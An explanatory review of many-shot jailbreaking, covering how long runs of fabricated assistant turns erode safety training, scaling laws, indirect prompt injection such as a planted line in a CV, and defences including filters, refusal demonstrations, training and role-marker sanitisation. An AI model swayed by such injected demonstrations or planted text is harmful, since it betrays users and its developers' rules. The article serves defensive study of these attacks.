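# Defences against in-context manipulation of language models, and how they hold as the attack grows

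## What is in-context manipulation, and where can a guardrail stand?

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and writes a continuation piece by piece. Companies train these models to be helpful assistants and to refuse certain requests. In-context manipulation is the attempt to undo that behaviour using only text in the prompt, without changing the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds). A guardrail is any measure meant to keep a model's behaviour within its developer's rules when someone tries to make it break them.

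### The prompt and its roles

A model can consider only what fits in its context window, the largest amount of text it can process at once. Developers measure the window in tokens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public rulebook for its models, defines tokens as atomic units of text, such as a word or a piece of a word.

The context window contains a conversation divided into messages, each with a role. A system message contains general instructions from whoever built the application, such as a shop's customer-service bot. User messages come from the person typing. Assistant messages are the model's replies so far, and tool messages contain the output of other programs, such as search results. Special markers between the messages identify each one's role for the model.

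The roles also affect which instructions take priority. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, proposed training models to prioritise system messages over user messages, and user messages over tool output. OpenAI, where they worked, now has a longer version of this ranking in its Model Spec, which places assistant messages and tool output last and gives them no authority.

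### Learning from demonstrations

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, showed how much a model can pick up from its prompt alone. A prompt might contain a few English sentences with their French translations, followed by one more English sentence for GPT-3 to translate. In this process, called in-context learning, the model picks up a task or behaviour from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Each example is a demonstration, or shot, and an n-shot prompt contains n of them. GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens typically had room for 10 to 100 shots.

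*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes in-context learning as a form of pattern completion, and nothing restricts the pattern to useful tasks. Suppose a developer has trained an assistant to be polite. Someone sends it a hundred exchanges in which a user asks an ordinary question and the assistant replies with an insult, and then asks it for advice on buying a guitar. The examples push the assistant towards another insult, against its training.

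Anil, Durmus and colleagues ran nearly this experiment in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. They collected 568 harmless questions written by people and had a model write insulting answers to them. They then showed Anthropic's Claude 2.0 increasing numbers of these question-answer pairs, followed by a new question. With about 8 pairs, more than half of the replies were insulting.

In principle, the ranking of roles already covers the invented insults, because they are assistant messages and OpenAI gives those no authority. OpenAI adds that a model should not let its own earlier messages influence how it interprets higher-level principles. But the ranking is mainly a way to settle conflicts between instructions, and a demonstration need not contain an instruction. It only makes one kind of reply more likely. Wallace and colleagues similarly observe that jailbreaks, or attempts to escape a model's safety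 training, often do not conflict with any earlier instruction in the prompt. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) still fits jailbreaks into the ranking, as user instructions that try to override a standing instruction to be safe. That description fits attackers who give orders better than those who only give examples. OpenAI also concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, so a rule in the document does not guarantee that a model will follow it.

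### Who writes which part

The main requirement for the plain attack is that the attacker can write the assistant's lines as well as the user's, which an ordinary chat window does not allow. Anil and colleagues noted that ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let people insert an invented history, so the plain attack required an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model.

APIs still let developers invent assistant turns. According to Anthropic's guide *Using the Messages API*, the caller normally sends the whole conversation with each request, and the earlier assistant turns need not have come from the model. OpenAI also lets developers send assistant messages that its model never generated. This has a legitimate use, because a few sample replies can quickly show a model the format or tone a developer wants. Some Anthropic models now reject requests that end in a partly written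 assistant reply, but invented turns earlier in the conversation are still possible.

Control of the prompt is therefore split. The company that trains the model controls the weights and can add its own messages and checks. The application builder writes the system message and decides what history to send with each request. Someone using the finished application controls only their own messages, but someone with direct API access has the same control as the builder and can write nearly everything the model reads. The model can't easily tell these people apart. OpenAI notes that in API applications, the model has no way of knowing whether a separate end user exists.

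Some attackers never talk to the model, but plant text where it will later retrieve it. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for these attacks. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of an employer who asks a model to assess a CV in which the applicant has inserted a line telling the model to recommend them. The attack deceives the employer, who is the user here. In the terms of *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), text from a source with no legitimate authority over the system has gained influence over it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) attributes the weakness to applications combining instructions and outside data in a single text, with no reliable boundary between them.

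Demonstrations could reach the model the same way. Anil and colleagues suggest that a legitimate-looking textbook could alter a model's behaviour once someone places it in the context window, but this is an educated guess that they did not test.

A good defence depends on whether the attacker is the user or a third party. If the user is attacking, the system can refuse the whole request and lose little. If a third party planted the text, refusing leaves an innocent user without an answer, so it is better to ignore the planted text and complete the task. Wallace and colleagues trained a model to do this with web search results, answering as though the injected text were absent. However, their method assumes that the planted text is an instruction, and a filter that looks for commands may miss an attack made up of examples.

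### From ten demonstrations to hundreds

In October 2023, Wei, Wang and colleagues studied both attack and defence by example in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. For the attack, they filled the prompt with exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. For the defence, which they named the in-context defence, they added one or two exchanges in which the assistant refused.

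The size of the context window limited the attack. The smaller open models the paper tested had windows of 4,096 tokens, which left room for only 10 to 15 demonstrations. OpenAI's GPT-4 could take 20. The 2024 revision of the paper reports that with 20 demonstrations, the attack on GPT-4 worked for 81% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of about 500 harmful requests, compared with 1% with five demonstrations.

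Meanwhile, context windows were growing fast. According to Anthropic's plain-language account, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2 April 2024), the typical window at the start of 2023 held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some models accepted a million or more, and Anil and colleagues cite 10 million at the top end. If 15 demonstrations fit into 4,096 tokens, more than 3,500 of the same size fit into a million.

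Anil and colleagues, whose study the announcement accompanied, used part of that space, testing prompts of up to 256 demonstrations and nearly 70,000 tokens. A many-shot attack is a prompt with tens to hundreds of demonstrations of misbehaviour, followed by the request the attacker cares about. (Anil and colleagues use the term for hundreds of demonstrations and call the short version few-shot.) The attack worked on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two models with openly available weights, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. All of these models date from 2023 and are now several generations old. Getting from Wei and colleagues' work to this result mostly required longer prompts, so Anthropic expected others to find the attack soon. It briefed other developers before publishing.

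### Four places for a guardrail

Between the arrival of a request and the delivery of a reply, a defender can step in at four points.

| Place | What happens there | What the defender must control and pay |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | A filter blocks the prompt or removes parts of it, or another model rewrites it. | The defender must control the path from the user to the model, and pays with extra processing and some harmless prompts blocked or garbled. |
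| In the prompt | The defender adds demonstrations of refusal or a written warning. | The defender must control the text around the user's message, and pays with a few more tokens per request and perhaps a more guarded assistant. |
| Inside the model | The developer trains the model to resist, or alters its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing the prompt. | The defender must control the weights or the machine that runs them, and pays in training effort and possible damage to useful abilities. |
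| After the model | A separate check examines the reply and can withhold it. | The defender must control the reply before the user sees it, and pays for a second model and some delay. |

The least selective defence applied before a prompt reaches the model is a limit on its length. Anthropic calls a shorter context window the simplest way to prevent the many-shot attack entirely, but would rather let its users keep long inputs. Filters are more selective, but they also make mistakes. Wei and colleagues warn that filters can reject an unacceptable number of harmless prompts, though their paper argues for a rival method.

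In their tests of that rival method, adding one or two refusals lengthened the running time by no more than 2%. The defender doesn't need access to the weights or have to change the system message, so a small business that builds on another company's model can use the method. The small increase in running time doesn't show how well a couple of refusals can hold out against hundreds of opposing examples.

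Only the company that trained a model, or someone running one with open weights, can work inside it. Wallace and colleagues did so when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the ranking of roles. Its robustness to jailbreaks rose by over 30% even though they had left jailbreaks out of the training data, but the model also began to ignore or refuse some harmless requests. Anil and colleagues raise the possibility that the many-shot attack relies on the same mechanism that lets a model learn a translation task from examples. If so, a developer may struggle to suppress the attack without weakening the model's ability to learn from examples.

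A check after the model is easier to do, at least in the case of the rude assistant, because it can look for an insult in the reply instead of predicting from a long prompt what the model will do. The drawback affects every user: the system must either hold the reply back until the check has finished or risk cutting it off halfway.

### Counting successes and mistakes

Two numbers describe how a guardrail performs. The attack success rate is the share of test requests on which the attack produces the forbidden behaviour. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is usually also reported as a share.

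In an example with invented figures, a tester sends the polite assistant 200 ordinary questions, each after a long run of insulting demonstrations, and gets 50 insults back, an attack success rate of 25%. With a guardrail, the same test produces 10 insults, a rate of 5%. The tester then sends 400 ordinary questions with no attack. The assistant refuses 4 of them (1%) without the guardrail and 12 (3%) with it.

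That trade looks worse when attacks are rare. Suppose the assistant handles a million requests a day and one in 10,000 is an attack. The guardrail then stops 20 of the 25 attacks that would have succeeded, but it also turns away about 20,000 more harmless requests than before, roughly a thousand for each attack it stops. Many people would accept that to prevent help with a weapon, but few would accept it to prevent rude replies, so the acceptable rate of over-refusal depends on the harm being prevented.

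Both numbers also depend on who decides what counts as a success or a refusal. Wei and colleagues searched replies for stock phrases of refusal, ran a second model as judge, and had a person decide when the two disagreed. For harmful requests, Anil and colleagues used Claude 2.0 itself as the judge, prompted with about 12 hand-labelled examples, and it agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 replies. A 2% error rate hardly matters when half of all attacks succeed, but it may be as large as the success rate itself once a guardrail has brought that down to 2%.

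## Why does the attack grow stronger with more demonstrations?

A success rate near zero doesn't show how close an attack is to working. If an assistant stays polite in all 200 tests with four insulting demonstrations, the tester can't tell whether eight would change that. Anil and colleagues therefore tracked a finer measure, the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a response. A response with a probability of 1% has a value of 4.6, one with a probability of 50% has 0.69, and a certain one has 0. A lower value means the response is more likely, and the value for an insult can fall long before the first insult appears.

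### The power law

As the number of demonstrations rose, the negative log-likelihood of the bad response fell along a regular curve:

average negative log-likelihood = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of demonstrations, and the average is over many test requests and many selections of demonstrations. The intercept C sets how high the curve starts, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls. K is a floor that the curve approaches as n grows but never crosses.

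When K is 0, taking logarithms of both sides gives log C − α log n on the right, so the curve is a straight line with slope −α on log-log axes. Each step along these axes multiplies the value instead of adding to it. Every doubling of n then multiplies the negative log-likelihood by 2^(−α), whether the attacker goes from 4 demonstrations to 8 or from 100 to 200. When K is positive, the curve levels off as n grows.

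To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose that C = 4 and α = 0.5, and that the assistant's insult is always the same single word, so its probability is easy to calculate.

| Demonstrations | Value with K = 0 | Probability of the insult | Value with K = 0.5 | Probability of the insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2% | 4.5 | 1% |
| 4 | 2 | 14% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 16 | 1 | 37% | 1.5 | 22% |
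| 64 | 0.5 | 61% | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.25 | 78% | 0.75 | 47% |

Without a floor, the insult eventually becomes almost certain, but a floor of 0.5 keeps its probability from passing 61%. A tester who stopped at 16 demonstrations could easily miss the bend in the curve and wrongly predict the effect of adding more.

Real responses are longer than one word, and the measure sums over every token. In the insult test, typical values were above 100, which means that the exact insult in the test set remained extremely improbable even when the model was insulting nearly everyone. This is because there are so many ways to be rude. For long answers, the curve shows the direction and speed of the change, but a tester has to sample replies to learn the success rate.

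The formula also breaks down with no demonstrations, because n^(−α) is infinite when n is zero. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues try a modified version that stays finite at zero and fits better when n is small. They concede that it may fit better only because it has one more adjustable parameter.

### What the attack did to the models of 2023

Anil and colleagues tested harmful requests on Claude 2.0 and found that the attack didn't work at all with 5 demonstrations but worked consistently with 256. The rise was clearest for requests for help with deception, where the success rate was about 1% with 8 demonstrations, 18% with 32, 51% with 128 and 73% with 205. Success rates for three other categories of harm were between 39% and 68% with 205 demonstrations, and the rates had not levelled off in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens.

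The number of demonstrations needed depended heavily on the behaviour. Insults made up most responses after about 8 demonstrations and more than 90% at 256. On yes-or-no questions designed to reveal malign personality traits, all five models in the study almost always gave the malign answer when the prompt held more than 128 demonstrations.

A separate group within the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded against Claude 2.0 on 31% of the 200 test requests. The best earlier attack in HarmBench's published results for that model, an automated method called PAIR, succeeded on 2%.

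Larger models were also more vulnerable. Within the Claude 2.0 family, they needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of success, and their exponents were larger, so they learned faster from each added demonstration. It is less clear whether this holds for in-context learning generally. In tests on an older family of models with up to 52 billion weights, a formula in which size changes the floor but not the exponent fit accurately on two harmless benchmarks, one of school mathematics and one of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The formula failed on one of the personality tests.

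### The same curve on harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues tested whether the attack is ordinary in-context learning with bad examples. They gave Claude 2.0, before its training as an assistant, increasing numbers of examples from six harmless benchmarks, including trivia, logic and common-sense questions. The negative log-likelihood of the correct answers also fell along power laws.

They call this "some evidence" of a related mechanism, which seems about right, because two processes can follow the same curve for different reasons. Many processes with diminishing returns also look like a power law over seven or eight doublings. The result does rule out the idea that the curve is peculiar to jailbreaks. If the mechanism is shared, something about how models process examples should produce a power law, and the paper offers a simplified model of what that could be.

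### An attention head that takes averages

Language models of this kind move information between positions in the text through components called attention heads. A head takes a weighted average of what it finds at earlier positions, with weights that add up to one. The simplified model has a single important head and works in three steps:

1. The model condenses each demonstration into a summary at its last token. For an insulting exchange about guitars, the summary would contain something like "reply rudely", mixed with accidental details such as the guitars.
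2. The head averages the summaries of all n demonstrations and passes the result to the final question.
3. The rest of the model answers the question using only that average.

As the number of demonstrations, n, grows, their accidental details cancel out and the average of their summaries approaches the summary of a typical demonstration, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A small error is as likely to push the answer one way as the other, so to a first approximation it has no effect on the expected result. The remaining effect depends on the square of the error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The expected success rate therefore equals a fixed limit plus a constant divided by n, which is a power law with an exponent of 1.

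The derivation doesn't fully explain the data. It fixes the exponent at 1, whereas the measured exponents varied with model size, though the paper notes that some ways of scoring the answer would change the predicted exponent. The sign of the constant also depends on how the rest of the model reacts to noise, so averaging alone explains why success levels off but not why it rises.

Anil and colleagues add in the same appendix that every prompt begins with a start marker, which also receives some attention. As demonstrations accumulate, the marker's share falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, and that attention shifts to the demonstrations. Their influence therefore grows, which helps explain the direction of the effect, but the exponent is again 1. Anil and colleagues left testing both mechanisms to later work.

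### Demonstrations as evidence

Another explanation treats the model as performing Bayesian inference, which means starting with a probability for each possibility and updating it as evidence comes in. On this account, the model has learned many kinds of speaker from its training text, and the prompt is evidence about which kind is speaking now.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds that the assistant in this conversation is rude start at one to a million, and that a rude assistant is twice as likely as a polite one to give each insulting reply. Each demonstration then doubles the odds. They reach about one to a thousand after ten insults, about even after twenty, and about a thousand to one in favour of rudeness after thirty.

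Wolf, Wies and colleagues proved a general result in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). As Anil and colleagues summarise it, if models do Bayesian inference over their context, then for any behaviour a model is capable of, some long enough prompt will elicit it. The result does not establish how long that prompt must be, and it depends on the assumption that models really are Bayesian.

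The two-speaker version doesn't produce the measured curve. Once the rude speaker is the more probable one, each further insult halves the remaining doubt, so the negative log-likelihood approaches its floor exponentially, much faster than any power law. A Bayesian account of real models has to either include many more kinds of speaker or give each new demonstration less weight than an independent piece of evidence.

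In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived a more flexible law, with separate terms for how probable each task is initially and how efficiently the model learns. It fitted results from GPT-2 models of several sizes as accurately as existing laws. They then used two common training methods to suppress a behaviour and tried to bring it back with demonstrations. They report that the law accurately predicted when the behaviour would return, in these controlled experiments and in real assistant models.

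Both kinds of law fit about equally well, so we can't tell from the shape of the curve which account is right. The Bayesian account has the advantage that its terms can be interpreted. In the invented example, one term is the starting odds of rudeness. If extra training lowered those odds from one in a million to one in a billion, about ten more insults would cancel the improvement.

Predicting results that weren't used in the fit is a harder test. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), which studies attacks on models that accept more than one kind of input, calibrated an S-shaped curve on part of its measurements and reports accurate predictions for the prompts it held out. Plotting the probability of rudeness against the number of insults in the two-speaker example also gives an S-shape. The paper's formula includes several features of the prompt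 besides the number of harmful demonstrations, so its accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of that number.

### Fine-tuning without a change of weights

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples, adjusting its weights to make those examples more likely. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* that reading harmful demonstrations has nearly the same effect on the model's answer as fine-tuning on them, even though the weights don't change. They base a defence on this idea.

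The evidence comes from the internal activations of two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, recorded at the end of a fixed harmful request with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations in front of it. The activations were projected onto a two-dimensional map on which harmful and harmless requests, presented alone, lie in separate regions. With one demonstration, the request was among the harmful ones. Each increase moved it further towards the harmless region, and with 16 it was entirely inside that region.

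This measures a real change inside the model as demonstrations are added, but the change may not track behaviour closely. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025), in *PANDAS*, ran the plain many-shot attack on the same Llama model and found that 16 demonstrations succeeded on only 16% of the requests in AdvBench. The two studies used different demonstrations, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a request can cross the map well before the model usually complies with it.

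The mathematics has a gap as well. Write g₁, g₂ and so on for the push that each of N demonstrations gives. The paper compares two shifts:

- Actual fine-tuning changes the weights in proportion to the sum, g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N.
- Reading the demonstrations changes the activations in proportion to (η/N) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N), where η is a step size.

If all the demonstrations push in a similar direction, the sum is 16 times as large for 16 demonstrations as for one. Dividing by N turns the sum into an average, which stays about the same size, so the formula predicts a steady drift only if η grows with N. If η grows in proportion to N, the average becomes a sum again and the formula again resembles fine-tuning.

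The derivation makes no such assumption. It requires only that η be small enough for the omitted terms not to matter, which will eventually stop being true if η keeps growing. The argument is therefore weakest for prompts with hundreds of demonstrations, which it was meant to explain.

Attention could make η grow. In a 32-shot prompt, Ma and colleagues measured the share of each demonstration's attention that went to earlier ones. The share rose at first, partly because later demonstrations have more text before them, and levelled off at about the 24th demonstration. But the attack's success rate on the same model kept rising, from 32% of AdvBench requests with 32 demonstrations to 45% with 64, so the rise in attention can explain only part of the attack's growing strength.

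### When more demonstrations stop helping

Under all these accounts, more demonstrations should help the attacker, or at least do no harm. Later tests on small open models gave more mixed results. The table shows Ma and colleagues' success rates for the plain attack on the 520 requests in AdvBench, counting a request as a success if any of three attempts worked.

| Model | 0 shots | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
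|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 3% | 16% | 32% | 45% | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 3% | 7% | 9% | 11% | 11% |
| GLM-4-9B | 1% | 34% | 34% | 32% | 36% | 33% |

On a subset of 50 requests, success against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 48% at 64 demonstrations to 42% at 128, a difference of three requests. The fall was smaller on the full set, from 45.0% to 41.9%, and on HarmBench, from 43.0% to 40.3%. Chance could easily produce declines of this size. The evidence that success stops rising against this model is stronger, because Chen and colleagues also found that it peaked at 64 demonstrations, in tests that went up to 256. In the same tests, success against Qwen2.5-7B kept rising, from 22.0% to 39.5%.

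Ma and colleagues suggest two reasons. Models of this size may accept long prompts without using everything in them well, or their developers may have trained them against this attack, perhaps with prompts of a particular length. Llama 3.1 did receive safety training aimed at long contexts. The results don't show which explanation is right.

Attack success rates also vary widely between studies. On AdvBench, Ma and colleagues never got above 11% against the Qwen model with the plain attack, while Chen and colleagues report 43.5% for the same model, with the same program judging the answers. Different demonstrations could explain the gap. Any single percentage for a model's vulnerability deserves a lot of caution.

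*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) uses fitted curves to estimate how a model would respond if its context window could hold more demonstrations. But a fall in the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer does not necessarily mean that the attack works, because the answer can become far more probable and still be less probable than a refusal. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the negative log-likelihood for Llama-3.1-8B fell steadily while the attack's success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range.

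### Length by itself

Adding demonstrations also makes the prompt longer, and the usual experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Kim and colleagues separated them by filling contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful exchanges of different lengths, so that 128, 512 or 2,048 exchanges took up the same space. The attack's success followed the number of tokens much more closely than the number of exchanges.

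In further tests, harmless exchanges, ordinary essays or meaningless placeholder text replaced the harmful exchanges. These often weakened safety as much as the harmful exchanges did, or more, especially on the Llama models. The attack's success also varied unevenly with length, rising early, falling, then rising again close to the maximum length. On this evidence, the length of the context is the main factor, and the models refuse less reliably as it grows.

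This evidence is limited because most of the tests also included an instruction written to make the model break its rules. With a benign instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was near its maximum length. The filler may therefore have weakened their resistance to a hostile instruction rather than made them unsafe on its own. The study also used only 50 requests, and its main tests covered only Llama and Qwen models.

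Length can't explain the insults, either. A question about guitars gives the assistant nothing to refuse, so a weaker habit of refusing wouldn't make it rude, and it has to learn the rudeness from the demonstrations. Length also wasn't enough to make Claude 2.0 answer harmful requests. Anil and colleagues found that prompts full of demonstrations about discrimination didn't get it to answer requests about deception.

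Kim and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B before its training as an assistant, and the results suggest how the two findings fit together. In that version, harmful demonstrations raised the attack's success rate and harmless ones did not, as in-context learning predicts. In the trained assistant, harmful demonstrations were less effective than before and harmless ones were more effective. The training seems to have weakened the effect of copying bad examples and left, or created, a separate weakness to long prompts. One model is weak evidence for this, but it would explain why studies of different models disagree about what drives the attack.

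### Newer models

Chen and colleagues report the newest figures for undefended commercial models. The plain attack succeeded about 10% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on both HarmBench and AdvBench. At 256 demonstrations, its success rate had reached 10.7% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% against DeepSeek-V3, and was still rising. These rates are far below those for Claude 2.0, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

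It is unclear how many demonstrations the 10% figure was measured with. The paper labels the results 32-shot, but its Llama and Qwen figures under that label match the peaks it reports elsewhere for longer attacks. These rates are also only a rough guide to the models people use now, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, and their makers have since released newer flagship models.

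A low success rate also does not show that the model itself resists the attack. Kim and colleagues left most commercial models out of their study because built-in safety filters prevented direct analysis, and such filters may account for some of the refusals here. The resistance did not extend to every attack either. Chen and colleagues recorded a 100% success rate against GPT-4o on AdvBench with an attack that escalates gradually over several turns.

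## Does a defence stop the attack or only delay it?

The curve that describes the attack also gives the number of demonstrations it needs. Choose a value L of the negative log-likelihood that is low enough for the attacker's purpose, and set the formula equal to it:

C × n^(−α) + K = L

Subtracting K and dividing by C gives n^(−α) = (L − K)/C. Turning both sides upside down gives n^α = C/(L − K), and raising both to the power 1/α gives the number of demonstrations at which the attack reaches L:

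n* = (C / (L − K))^(1/α)

This has an answer only if L is greater than K. Otherwise the curve levels off before it reaches L, and no number of demonstrations is enough.

Suppose that C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0 (these figures are invented), and that the attacker is satisfied with L = 2, about a 14% chance of a one-word insult. Then n* = (8/2)² = 16. The table shows what happens when a defence changes C, α or K. The last column is for an attacker who wants L = 1, a 37% chance.

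| Defence | C | α | K | Demonstrations to reach L = 2 | Demonstrations to reach L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 16 | 64 |
| Doubles C | 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 64 | 256 |
| Halves α | 8 | 0.25 | 0 | 256 | 4,096 |
| Raises K to 1.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 256 | Never |
| Raises K to 3 | 8 | 0.5 | 3 | Never | Never |

Doubling C delays the attack. The attacker needs four times as many demonstrations to reach either L = 2 or L = 1, but reaching 1 still takes four times as many as reaching 2. Halving α slows the attack, so that reaching 1 takes sixteen times as many demonstrations as reaching 2. Raising K can stop the attack. With K at 1.5, the attacker can still reach 2 but never 1, and with K at 3 it can reach neither.

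A tester who stopped at 32 demonstrations would see the attack fall short of L = 2 in all four defended cases, but couldn't tell from that which kind of defence was in use. When people say that a defence fails beyond a threshold, they mean n*. A test that ends before n* shows only that n* is larger than the number of demonstrations tested. n* is not a safe limit either, because the curve is an average and some requests will succeed with fewer demonstrations.

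A delay may still be enough for a defender. If the context window runs out before the attack reaches n*, the attack fails, and Anil and colleagues accept that a higher C might be enough for a model with a limited window. The length of the delay depends on the exponent α. Doubling C multiplies n* by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5 but 1,024 when α is 0.1, so on a shallow curve even a modest rise in C could push n* beyond the context window.

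Relying on this has two problems. First, context windows grow. Going from 4,000 tokens to a million is a 250-fold increase, and to keep up in the invented example, a defender would have to multiply C by about 16. Second, attackers can lower C again. Anil and colleagues found that combining the many-shot attack with some other jailbreaks reduced the number of demonstrations it needed. If such a combination halved C, the defender who had doubled it would be back at 16 demonstrations. Anil and colleagues therefore doubt that any defence that leaves the exponent unchanged can last.

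### Training that raised only the intercept

The best measurements of these numbers are for training as a defence. Companies usually train an assistant in two stages. First, in supervised learning, the model learns to imitate good replies. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies, a second model (the preference model) scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

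Anil and colleagues measured the attack's curve at several points during the ordinary version of both stages. As training went on, C rose, so the model became less likely to insult anyone when it had seen few demonstrations or none. The exponent did not fall. (One caption in the paper has the intercept falling, but the text and the other captions have it rising.)

Reinforcement learning can also change how sharply a model concentrates its probability on its most likely replies, which might have moved the curve without making the model any safer. In a test of this, rescaling Claude 2.0's probabilities by various amounts moved the curve, but much less than reinforcement learning had.

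They then trained on the attack itself. In the supervised version, the demonstration questions, the demonstration answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, and the model learned to give a harmless final answer in all eight combinations. The training prompts held up to 10 demonstrations and the test prompts up to 30. After more than a billion tokens of this training, C had again risen and α had hardly changed.

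The same training had a different effect with good examples. It flattened the curve for harmless answers, meaning the trained model was as likely to answer properly without examples as with them. Bad examples still changed its behaviour, so it seems to have learned to behave better by default but not to ignore the examples it was shown.

The reinforcement learning version used a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet been through that stage. The researchers replaced the harmful requests in its usual training mix with many-shot prompts of up to 10 demonstrations. The attack could still work on this model, so it produced bad replies for the preference model to penalise. Training again raised C and left the exponent unchanged. Changing the share of these prompts, up to half of the mix, made no qualitative difference. K did not shift noticeably in any of the experiments either.

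The rise in C is hard to interpret in the reinforcement learning runs, because the harmless test answers also became less likely. Anil and colleagues suggest that the model's style had moved away from the wording of those answers. That change in style could also have made the harmful test answers less likely. If so, the training delayed the attack less than the curves indicate.

Their conclusion that such training can't protect a model at arbitrary lengths is also an extrapolation, since the supervised test stopped at 30 demonstrations. It depends on the exponent staying the same beyond that point, as it did in their tests of Claude 2.0 with hundreds of demonstrations. They don't rule out that a different kind of training would do better.

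### Lower odds, same knowledge

Under the Bayesian account, training might only delay the attack. It may lower the starting odds of rudeness, but the model can still predict how a rude assistant talks, so enough examples can still make rude replies likely.

Arora and colleagues tested this on small models, with up to 114 million weights, which they trained on text from five artificial sources. They then trained each model further on only one source and fitted their Bayesian law to see what had changed. A little extra training greatly changed the probability that a model gave each source at the start of a text, but not its knowledge of what text from the other sources looks like. Larger models needed more of this extra training before the suppressed sources stopped reappearing.

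They repeated this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. DPO changed more of what the models knew, but it also made text from the favoured source less likely, a known fault of the method.

Arora and colleagues also compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after Meta trained it as an assistant. The training lowered the fitted starting probability of unsafe behaviour, but with enough demonstrations it still became the most probable explanation of the prompt. They suggest that companies may spend too little on this kind of training, relative to the original training, to change what a model knows.

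If this argument is right, enough training would stop the attack. That could take a lot of training, because the heaviest runs in the artificial experiments were comparable in scale to the original training of the largest model. The argument also depends on reading the terms of the Bayesian law literally, which the law's fit to the data doesn't justify.

The two accounts also differ on the size of the delay. In the power law, a higher C multiplies the number of demonstrations the attacker needs. In the previous section's two-speaker example, lowering the odds adds only a fixed number to it, which is much worse for the defender once prompts hold hundreds of demonstrations.

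### A model whose curve went flat

In 2025, Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery got a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. When they fine-tuned the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, the exponent changed. Panickssery also co-wrote the Anthropic study.

A typical attack example would show the assistant insulting the user dozens of times and then answering the last question politely. Only that last answer counted in training. The insult prompts held 8 to 65 demonstrations, and the prompts with answers to harmful questions held 8 to 49. The training data also included ordinary conversations and some number-sequence puzzles solvable only by learning from examples, to preserve the model's other abilities.

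Half of the attack examples used the model's real role markers, and the other half put the whole invented conversation inside a single user message with made-up speaker labels. The second format was meant to prepare the model for input sanitisation, in which whoever runs the model removes real role markers from the user's text. An attacker can then use only made-up labels, and the model has to infer who is supposed to be speaking.

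Ackerman and Panickssery tested the two defences separately and together, with 100 attacks from each of four sets. The third set of harmful questions used 28 demonstrations, and the other three sets used 48. The table gives the share of replies that one judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated appropriate.

| Test set | No defence | Sanitisation | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |
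| Harmful questions, same source as the training data | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, second source | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, third source | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |

The insult attack was by far the strongest. The untrained model was polite in 98% of replies with no demonstrations, but in only 58% with four. A second judge, GPT-4 Turbo, gave mostly similar figures, although it accepted 46% of the insult replies after sanitisation alone, compared with Sonnet's 27%. Sanitisation alone was therefore not enough by either judge's ratings, even though the two differed on many individual replies.

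Ackerman and Panickssery fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the average negative log-likelihood per token. For insults, a negative slope means that the model becomes more likely to insult as the prompt contains more of them. The slope was −0.013 both with no defence and with sanitisation, which raised the curve without flattening it and so only delayed the attack. Training made the line nearly flat, with a slope of 0.001. With both defences the slope was 0.005, so further insults made the model very slightly less likely to insult.

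Sanitisation did more against harmful questions, where it flattened the curve as well as raising it, but it may not work as well on other models. When Anil and colleagues replaced the standard markers in attacks on Claude 2.0, the exponent stayed about the same, and the change in the intercept appeared to help the attacker. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama-3.1-8B resists these attacks partly because it is too weak to follow unfamiliar labels. A more capable model would not have that protection.

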